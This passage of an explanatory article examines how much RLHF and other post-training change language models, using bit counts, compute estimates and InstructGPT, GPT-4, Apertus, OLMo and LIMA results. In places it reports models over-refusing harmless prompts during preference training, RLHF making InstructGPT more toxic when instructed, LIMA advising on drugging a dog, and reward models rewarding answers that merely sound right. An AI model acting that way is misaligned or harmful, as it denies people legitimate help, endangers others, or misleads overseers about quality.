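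The true limit lies between the two, depending on how many prompts had four answers and how many had nine. Counting each pair as a separate bit would overestimate the information, because if a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, ranking A above C adds none.

The next table compares the rankings with the other sources of information. It uses Ord's figure of 3 bits per token for text, which is only a rough average.

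| Training signal | Amount | Bits for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's pretraining text | About 300 billion tokens | About 3 | About 110 gigabytes |
| InstructGPT's demonstrations (SFT) | About 560,000 tokens | About 3 | About 210 kilobytes |
| InstructGPT's rankings (RLHF) | About 33,000 rankings | At most 4.6 to 18.5 | At most 19 to 76 kilobytes |
| Thinking Machines' maths run (RLVR) | 320,000 attempts | At most 1 | At most 40 kilobytes |
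| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (RLVR) | 5.3 million attempts | At most 1 | At most 0.7 megabytes |

By this count, the rankings held less than a millionth of the information in the pretraining text. The same RLHF run used 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, so its share of compute was more than 20,000 times its share of information.

The limit for the rankings is too high, partly because labellers disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues report that two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If every pair has a shared preference and each labeller reports it with the same reliability, that agreement implies each labeller is right about 84% of the time. Each choice then carries only about 0.36 bits about the shared preference. This is a rough estimate, because real pairs vary in difficulty and some disagreements reflect different tastes rather than mistakes, but a good part of the 76 kilobytes was probably noise.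 Labellers could also mark answers as tied, and the reward model's training dropped those pairs, which lowers the figure further.

The count leaves out much of what shaped the model. It was first trained on demonstrations, which at 3 bits per token carried several times as much information as the rankings. The prompts also carried information, since the 31,000 used in PPO came from customers and showed what they wanted help with. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, which affected the rankings throughout, although the text of the instructions didn't go into the reward model.

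The largest omission is what the reward model had already learned. It started as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on a set of public language tasks. Such a model can already detect whether an answer is clear, rude, off the subject or likely to be true. The rankings only had to show which of these distinctions people cared about, and how much, which takes far fewer bits than teaching the distinctions themselves. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do clearly better than chance, and those comparisons carry at most one bit each, or about 250 bytes in total.

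This makes it hard to assign credit. When a reward model scores an accurate answer above a vague one, it can tell them apart mostly because of pretraining, but it favours accuracy because the labellers did. Both influences then change the language model. Counting only the rankings credits RLHF with just the labellers' preference, while counting everything in the reward model's weights would also credit it with what that model learned in pretraining.

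### A few bits aimed at the task

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, found the information argument convincing at first but couldn't reconcile it with how well reinforcement learning was working. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he points out that reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and that gains sometimes show up after ten. Ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. If the number of bits determined how much a model learns, ten steps of pretraining should achieve more than ten steps of reinforcement learning.

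He answers that the bits carry different kinds of information. The single bit at the end of an attempt indicates only whether the attempt succeeded. Pretraining gives a model a huge amount of information about which token comes next, but most of it has little to do with succeeding at any particular task. The exact word in the middle of a solution seldom decides whether the solution works, so most of what the model learns from predicting that word is noise for the task.

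*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar argument more formally. If a model writes k answers to a prompt and each one passes or fails, the useful information is at most k bits. The answers may run to thousands of tokens, but the model wrote them itself, so without the rewards they contain nothing useful about how to do better. Over many samples, the signal from features that correlate with success accumulates, while the signal from irrelevant features averages out. A demonstration contains many more bits, but nothing in it marks which ones matter. If an expert's solution uses a sound method and a lot of semicolons, SFT teaches both.

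Millidge compares this to the end of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Performance then improves suddenly, because smaller steps let the model learn fine detail that noise had obscured. This improvement is spread across everything that next-token prediction covers, so each ability gains only a little. Reinforcement learning reduces the noise for one kind of task, so performance on that kind of task improves a lot, while other abilities stay the same or get slightly worse.

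As evidence, Millidge says that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though SFT gets a signal from every token. But selecting the successful answers already uses the pass-or-fail bit, and SFT may do worse partly because this selection discards the failures, which reinforcement learning also learns from. Millidge labels the essay speculative, and it contains no new experiments.

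Millidge concedes most of the original argument. He agrees that reinforcement learning provides few bits of information, so it works only where a strong base model is already close to the desired behaviour, and it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had similarly argued that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a reasonable level. Millidge gives the same reason for the growing importance of midtraining, which trains the model on text resembling the target behaviour so that reinforcement learning has less to add. He also notes that a small change in a large model's parameters can produce a large change in its behaviour.

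Ord had anticipated part of this reply. He stresses that his figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and that much of what is on the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is worth little to a user. He thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, while pretraining teaches a bit of everything. If that is right, the shortage of bits should limit the breadth of what reinforcement learning teaches. He expected fewer surprises like those that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4, when users kept finding abilities that nobody had trained for. Ord and Millidge therefore both expect large changes in whatever the reward measures and small ones elsewhere.

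RLHF fits this picture less well than RLVR does. Millidge assumes for the sake of argument that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. RLHF's reward model only approximates this, so some of the few bits it provides are misleading, and over-optimisation makes the problem worse. But RLHF also has an unusually broad target, which is answers that people prefer. A reward for being polite, cautious or thorough is relevant to almost every prompt, while a reward for solving equations mainly affects how the model handles equations. So even if reinforcement learning changes only what it rewards, RLHF could still affect most of what a user sees.

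### What a count of bits can measure

With n bits of feedback, training can choose between at most 2ⁿ different models. For InstructGPT's rankings, that is at most 2 to the power of 609,000, which leaves ample room for models that differ in every behaviour anyone might test. But training can't put a large body of new and unpredictable facts into a model if the feedback doesn't contain them. As plain text, 609,000 bits (76 kilobytes) is about 13,000 words, and the rankings contained no such text.

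The bit count therefore supports the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about where a model's knowledge comes from. InstructGPT must have learned its history, chemistry and French almost entirely in pretraining, because the rankings contained too little information to teach them. The bit count doesn't establish the hypothesis's other claim, that later training mainly changes style and format. A single bit could decide whether a bilingual model replies in English or French, which is arguably a matter of style, but a single bit could also decide whether it helps with requests for malware, which clearly isn't.

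A model can also take in a lot of information without its behavior changing much. If a developer trained a model on a list of ten million random passwords, the model would take in far more bits than InstructGPT got from all its rankings, but most users would never notice a difference.

The number of bits in the feedback doesn't determine how much RLHF changes a model, because the model learns a preference once and applies it repeatedly. For example, a KL divergence of 10 nats, the measure used in the previous section, is about 14 bits per answer. Across the 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's PPO training, a shift of that size would add up to about 450,000 bits, and the total would keep growing with every new prompt even though the rankings stayed the same. Nobody can therefore convert "a millionth of the information" into a share of behaviour, and measuring how much behaviour changed requires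 testing the models.

### Compute since 2024

Post-training's share of compute stayed small for several years after InstructGPT. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI dates the end of this pattern to around September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model and developers found that extra post-training compute had become worthwhile.

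Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train needs only $20 million of pretraining, which raises post-training's share of the total from 1% to 9% with no extra spending on it. Developers also spent more on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much more than a year, since post-training would soon make up most of the budget.

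xAI announced in July 2025 that it had got there. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says that the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with over ten times as much compute as before. The Information reported the comparison as ten times what xAI had spent on reinforcement learning for Grok 3, the previous model.

It isn't clear whether "pretraining scale" refers to chip time or operations. The two differ because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers one token at a time, which leaves a lot of a chip's capacity idle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak capacity. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. At the middle of each range, an hour of pretraining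 involves between two and seven times as many operations as an hour of reinforcement learning. If xAI meant equal time, reinforcement learning would account for about 12% to 30% of Grok 4's operations rather than half.

Cursor built the coding model in *Introducing Composer 1.5* from the same pretrained model as before, but scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold. It says the compute for post-training "even surpasses the amount used to pretrain the base model". Sutskever had said much the same about the industry in general, but on hearsay, whereas Cursor is describing its own model. Cursor doesn't give the size of the base model, though, and post-training can exceed the pretraining compute of a small model much more easily than that of one of the largest. This is firm evidence that post-training can use more compute than pretraining, but not that it already does at the leading laboratories.

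Few figures for those laboratories are public. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says that reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of training cost when OpenAI made o1 and o3. It also warns against reading much into OpenAI's published charts, because their compute axes have no numbers.

Even a reliable figure for post-training's share of the final training run would leave out most research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on this compute in 2024, and about 12% and 23% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Much of that work may have gone into designing post-training, but the estimates don't separate it out.

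The stages also affect each other, so any division between them is somewhat artificial. Before applying reinforcement learning to its later model Composer 2, Cursor continued pretraining an open model, Kimi K2.5, on data with a lot of code. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the better the model became at predicting text, the better it did after reinforcement learning. Part of the final gain therefore comes from both stages together, just as the reward model's judgements come partly from pretraining and partly from the labellers.

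Almost all of this growth is in RLVR. xAI says it expanded its "verifiable training data" from maths and coding to many other fields, and Cursor trains its models on programming tasks that it can check by running tests. Neither company gives a figure for training on human preferences. Human comparisons are harder to scale up than automatic checks because people have to make them. If RLHF stays the same size while RLVR grows to rival pretraining, RLHF's share of the compute will shrink, even if it changes the model's answers as much as before.

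## Human ratings and test scores before and after RLHF

People strongly prefer a model's answers after RLHF, but its scores on multiple-choice exams hardly change. OpenAI reported the preference for InstructGPT in 2022 and the nearly unchanged scores for GPT-4 in 2023. These results are compatible because multiple-choice exams don't measure most of what RLHF improves. RLHF can also make a model worse at some tasks, and raters sometimes reward qualities, such as length, that don't make an answer better.

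### What InstructGPT's labellers preferred

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, rank answers and do most of the final judging. The main test used prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Labellers compared each model's answers with those of a 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

Labellers rated PPO highest, followed by SFT, then GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (one that puts some worked examples before the request), and plain GPT-3 lowest. In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

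The small model scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, while the large GPT-3 scored 79%, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the small model's win. The examples that Ouyang and colleagues give suggest that it won by following instructions better. Given a French prompt requesting a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, while the large InstructGPT model wrote the story.

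Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the model did more than learn the particular tastes of the people who trained it. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The other test prompts had been written for early InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

### How much a prompt or SFT achieves alone

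The 85% figure includes the effect of SFT. InstructGPT's win rate of 73% (plus or minus 2 points) against the SFT model is more relevant to RLHF.

The Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models can put these results on one scale. An 85% win rate corresponds to a gap of 1.73 between two models' scores, 73% to a gap of 1.01, and 71% to a gap of 0.90. On this scale, SFT covers about 40% of the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, and the remaining 60% comes after SFT. A few-shot prompt covers about half the distance without any training. This would put the prompt slightly ahead of SFT, whereas the labellers ranked SFT higher, but the difference is within the margin of error.

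This split is approximate for other reasons too. The prompt and the SFT model both benefited from the reward model, and so from the human rankings. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that got GPT-3 the highest reward. The team also used the reward model to choose the final SFT model. PPO didn't start from that model, which had gone through the demonstrations 16 times, but from a version that had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. The 73% therefore compares two final models rather than one model before and after PPO, although the starting version seemed to make little difference to the result.

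Some narrower tests, such as TruthfulQA, show more clearly what each stage changed. Many of TruthfulQA's 817 questions invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, an automatic grader rated 25% of GPT-3's answers as both true and informative. The figure was 27% for SFT, 75% for PPO and 69% for PPO-ptx, the version with extra pretraining text. SFT raised the share of true answers from 28% to 52%, but mostly with uninformative answers, so almost all of the useful improvement came with reinforcement learning. The size of this effect depends on the prompt and the grader, though. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, PPO-ptx reached only 49%, and human graders found a small but significant improvement over GPT-3.

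RLHF also made the toxicity of the model's text depend far more on its instructions. Without special instructions, InstructGPT's text was about as toxic as GPT-3's. On an automatic scale from 0 to 1, InstructGPT's toxicity averaged 0.20 when it was told to be respectful and 0.40 when it was told to be biased. For both GPT-3 and the SFT model, the difference was only about 0.05. RLHF had made the model follow instructions more closely, including harmful ones, because the labellers had put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training.

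### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

Scores on single exams moved in both directions, with 13 going up and 15 going down:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF |
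|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| Medical self-assessment | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

Chance could account for any one of these changes, so they don't show that RLHF improved GPT-4's knowledge of chemistry or worsened its knowledge of economics. The drop in microeconomics is four questions, and the drop in SAT Math is three. The model also wrote its explanations with some randomness, so a second run would have given somewhat different scores. Treating the two runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 points on the overall average. The comparison therefore rules out a large general change in exam performance, but not a small one.

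The test format also made the task much easier for the base model. Each prompt began with several questions from a similar exam, with sample explanations and answers, so the base model only had to continue the pattern by writing an explanation and picking a letter. This removes the main difficulty people have with base models, which is getting them to attempt the task at all. The score doesn't depend on whether an answer is clear, suitably long, polite or in the format the user wanted, either. OpenAI left essays and other free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of asking them probably favoured a model that could follow instructions.

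Customers mostly used InstructGPT for tasks unlike exam questions. According to Ouyang and colleagues, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN and T0 models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. Customers would therefore have found a model trained on a million test-like examples less useful than InstructGPT, which was trained on 13,000 prompts with demonstrations.

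The GPT-4 report also includes a test on which RLHF made a big difference, TruthfulQA. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, the previous generation, but improved greatly after RLHF. This test is also multiple-choice, so the format alone doesn't hide every effect of RLHF. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are popular sayings and myths, which a text predictor is likely to favour because people write them so often. RLHF can change which of two familiar answers the model picks, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to answer an exam question on calculus. However, OpenAI didn't check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions. It also compared a base model with a finished one, so SFT may account for part of the gain.

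### The alignment tax

Researchers call a loss of performance on other tasks the alignment tax. InstructGPT's tax is easy to see in the scores that Ouyang and colleagues give for each stage. These are for the 175-billion-parameter models with few-shot prompts:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
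| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

With plain PPO, scores fell by almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. SFT caused some of the decline, including all of it on HellaSwag, but the larger losses in reading and translation came with PPO. The RTE score rose at every stage, so only some abilities got worse.

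Part of the drop in test scores may come from the format of the answers. SQuADv2 and DROP score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, and translation tests also compare wording. A correct answer in a full, friendly sentence would lose points on all of them. The published scores don't separate this effect from a real loss of ability.

The extra text in PPO-ptx removed most of the loss in test scores. With few-shot prompts, PPO-ptx recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and most of it on DROP and translation. It did less well without examples in the prompt. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, SFT 15.8, PPO 13.1 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of that loss came with SFT, and PPO-ptx hardly reduced it.

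A stronger KL penalty didn't work as a substitute. When the team raised the penalty to 100 times its default value on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't fully recover, and the reward fell a lot. This makes sense because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts don't require. For example, the KL divergence can be small on customers' requests even if the model has become much worse at translation.

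### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be right. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 0.2.

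OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. Post-training made the probabilities a much less reliable guide to whether an answer was correct, though it barely changed the model's exam scores.

The reweighting formula shows how RLHF could cause this. Suppose a base model gives option A a 70% probability, such answers are right 70% of the time, and people prefer A to the only alternative 70% of the time, which means a reward gap of 0.85. With β = 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.2), or about 70, and the probability of A rises above 99%. The model still picks A and is still right 70% of the time, but its probability no longer matches its accuracy, because RLHF trains it to choose answers that score well rather than to estimate how often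 they are right.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attributed worse calibration to SFT rather than RLHF. They measured the calibration error of LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, after each step of training, using ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Fine-tuning on instructions and answers (a form of SFT) generally made calibration worse, and longer training made it worse still. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, and smaller with more varied conversations written by volunteers. When the researchers then applied PPO to the Alpaca-trained model, its calibration didn't get significantly worse over three passes through the data.

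The two findings conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI compared the model before and after all of post-training, so its chart can't show which stage damaged calibration. Zhu and colleagues tested the stages separately, but their test of RLHF was mild. They ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their own SFT experiments had shown that LoRA limits the harm to calibration. The model was also badly calibrated before PPO, and GPT-4 rather than people had ranked the answers for the reward model. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can damage calibration, but weak evidence that full-strength RLHF doesn't.

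Later work hasn't settled whether instruction tuning and RLHF each hurt calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) state in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that both do, but this is a position paper with no new experiments. It cites the GPT-4 report, which supports the claim only for the two stages combined. They also checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

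A model can express confidence in several ways. OpenAI and Zhu et al. measured token probabilities, which most users never see. Users see statements such as "I am 80% sure", hedging, or refusals. In models trained to follow instructions, the stated figure is sometimes more accurate than the token probabilities. RLHF could therefore damage one kind of calibration while leaving another intact or improving it.

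### What the preference stage adds in open models

Few developers publish a copy of their model from each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models whose developers have done so: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The Apertus developers, a group of Swiss public institutions, also report detailed scores at each stage for an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model.

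In their recipe, SFT comes first, then RLVR, then DPO. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, report the following percentages just before and just after DPO, with the models' optional thinking mode switched off:

| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Charter alignment (the developers' published principles) | 34.3 | 56.8 | 50.9 | 72.2 |
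| BFCL v3 (using tools) | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
| ACPBench (reasoning about plans) | 31.2 | 37.9 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 43.0 | 49.4 | 44.4 | 56.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 39.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.8 | 89.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
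| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| Average of 37 development benchmarks | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out benchmarks | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

Scores rose most in chat, adherence to the developers' principles and tool use, but they also rose in maths and on exam questions. On the development benchmarks, DPO added 5.5 points to the smaller model's average and 5.9 to the larger one's, while the RLVR stage before it had added 2.0 and 3.1. This is evidence that preference training affects more than style.

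The held-out benchmarks are a better test because the developers didn't look at them when choosing between versions. On these benchmarks, DPO added 2.4 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 for RLVR. Most of the smaller model's gain from DPO came from one benchmark, AGIEval. With thinking on, DPO's held-out gains were 1.6 and 2.9 points. Six benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the preference stage's general benefit is much smaller than the development scores imply.

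Some of the gains only made up for earlier losses. The larger model's MMLU score had fallen from 75.1% to 72.0% during RLVR, so only about 2 of the 5 points that DPO added were an improvement on SFT. Xu and colleagues also found that refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose sharply during the preference stages. A further stage then trained the smaller model on the developers' principles, which added about 10 points on those principles and 10 on AlpacaEval but lowered MATH by 3 points and tool use by almost 5.

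These figures measure a different kind of training from InstructGPT's RLHF. Judge models, rather than paid labellers, scored the answers in the Apertus preference data. For OLMo 3, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO between SFT and RLVR. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes DPO as a cheap and stable way to learn preferences. Many of OLMo 3's preference pairs involve no judgement of the answers. Instead, a model with 32 billion parameters writes the preferred answer and one with 0.6 billion writes the rejected one (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Training on such pairs may pass on some of the larger model's skill, so an improvement in maths after DPO doesn't show that human preferences would have produced it.

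As in the experiment on political stances, the model learned little from pairs of answers with little contrast. When the OLMo team updated its data with better models and a better judge, the results did not improve and sometimes got worse. The team suspected this was because both answers in a pair were now good, and it solved the problem by including weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one. More data didn't always help either. Scores on different tasks peaked after different amounts of preference training and then fell, and adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding. A figure from one training recipe may therefore not apply to another.

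### What raters reward

Raters and AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and large models write more than small ones. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred answer in a pair is often much longer than the rejected one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. The OLMo team limited this in its chat data by keeping only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. Longer answers do help on reasoning tasks, where a model can work through a problem as it writes.

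Apertus shows how large this effect can be. RLVR shortened the 70-billion-parameter model's average answer on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens to 253, and the first part of the DPO stage then lengthened it to 495. Over the whole DPO stage, the model's AlpacaEval score more than doubled, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Some of that gain may come from the judge favoring longer answers, and some from fuller answers that users would also prefer, but the published scores don't separate the two.

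People's ratings also depend on what the developer tells them to value. OpenAI told labellers to reward humility about what a model can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that the result was impossible to predict accurately because it depended on factors such as the cannonball's size, weight and density. It then listed several possible outcomes, including merely knocking the pumpkin over. A labeller following the instructions might well have ranked this above a blunt statement that the pumpkin would be destroyed, even though the blunt answer is better.

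In some cases there is independent evidence that the preferred answers were better. On tasks that required using only the information in the prompt, such as summarising, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also kept to explicit limits, such as a number of paragraphs, more often. Both improvements help users, and labellers can check them by reading the prompt and the answer.

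Ratings are less reliable when checking an answer takes expertise. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip prompts they weren't qualified to judge, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about specialist questions. The labellers also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. OpenAI used one labeller for most training comparisons, although two labellers often disagreed. When the reward is built from such judgements, a model can increase it by being right or merely sounding right, and it's impossible to tell which happened from the ratings alone.

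Test scores can miss bad behaviour, so the OLMo developers didn't rely on them alone. They ran the final reinforcement learning stage on two versions of the model from the DPO stage. One had the best average score. The other scored slightly lower but did better in what they call a "vibe test", in which people tried the model and looked for such behaviour.

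## Replacing RLHF with a few examples or a prompt

If RLHF adds little to a model, a much simpler method should be able to replace it. In 2023, researchers tried SFT on 1,000 examples and then a prompt containing three examples, and both came surprisingly close to RLHF-trained models on open-ended requests. Both did much worse on maths and follow-up questions, and the model trained on 1,000 examples also did badly on safety. Most of these experiments replaced SFT and RLHF together, so they are better evidence about post-training as a whole than about RLHF.

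### A thousand examples and no RLHF

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can write a forum argument, an encyclopaedia entry or a helpful reply, and on this view later training only has to teach it to pick the helpful reply. They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough.

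The researchers tested this on LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. They produced the model LIMA by SFT on 1,000 prompts with answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 50 from a collection of standard language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant.

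Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of its comparisons. The team also graded 50 of LIMA's answers without comparing them to others, and rated half of them excellent and six as failures.

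LIMA's results are good evidence that a little SFT can turn a strong base model into a usable assistant. They don't show how much RLHF would have added, because the team didn't train a second LIMA with RLHF. The rival models differed from LIMA in pretraining as well as post-training, so differences between the base models may explain why LIMA beat DaVinci003 and lost to GPT-4. InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model is better evidence of how much RLHF adds, because both models came from GPT-3.

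The training set also contained more text than you might expect from 1,000 examples. Its answers total about 685,000 tokens, more than the roughly 560,000 in InstructGPT's demonstrations, because wikiHow articles are long. The data also reflected human preferences. The team took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and the top answer to each, provided that answer had a score of at least 10. The votes of the site's users therefore partly took the place of the labellers' rankings used in RLHF.

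In further tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Filtering the answers for quality raised ChatGPT's rating of the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale, while a 16-fold increase in the number of examples made no difference. Adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training set raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues took this as a sign that the base model could already hold a conversation and needed only a few examples to do it.

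LIMA was less dependable on harmful requests. Its training set had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user described a plan to drug a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak answer. Their main test used one answer per prompt, so it couldn't measure how often that happens.

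### Which tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing models token by token. One pair was Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, then checked how highly the base model ranked the chat model's next token.

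On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. The researchers called the remaining 7.8% shifted. Many of these were words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and others belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts were mostly in unshifted tokens, such as those for the breed's name, weight and length in an answer about the Chihuahua. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

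Two models trained with SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, also had few shifted tokens, and many of the shifted words were the same. So SFT can produce this pattern without RLHF, and the comparison doesn't show what RLHF added.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment mainly teaches the style of an AI assistant. But in this test, the base model only predicted what came next at each point in an answer the chat model had written. The base model can fluently continue an answer that begins "Thank you for asking! The", but on its own it might have started by writing another question. Some of the agreement between the models is also automatic, since any competent model can complete "Chihuahua" from the first part of the word.

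A shift of 7.8% also adds up over a whole answer. Suppose each token has a 7.8% chance of shifting, independently of the others. A 200-token answer then contains 200 × 0.078, or about 16, shifted tokens, and the chance that it contains none is:

0.922²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000009, or about 1 in 11 million

Real shifts cluster near the start of an answer, so unchanged answers are probably less rare than they would be if shifts were independent. But an early change can redirect everything that follows. Changing the first word from "Sure" to "Sorry", for example, may lead to an almost entirely different answer. Counting "cannot" as a stylistic token also hides a change that matters a great deal to the person who asked.

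Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, measured what such tokens do by inserting them. They let a large base model write, and whenever its most likely token had a probability below 30% or 40%, they inserted a word from a much smaller tuned model. With Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, the small model supplied about 5% of the tokens. Across 11 benchmarks, the average scores were:

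- 12.4% for the 27-billion-parameter base model
- 55.7% for the small tuned model, with 2 billion parameters
- 70.3% for the two together
- 74.4% for the tuned version of the large model

The combination beat the small model, so the large base model must have contributed knowledge that the small one lacked. That supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. But changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect, since changing one in twenty raised the score from 12% to 70%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar result for RLVR, where swapping a small fraction of tokens could restore or destroy the gains from training.

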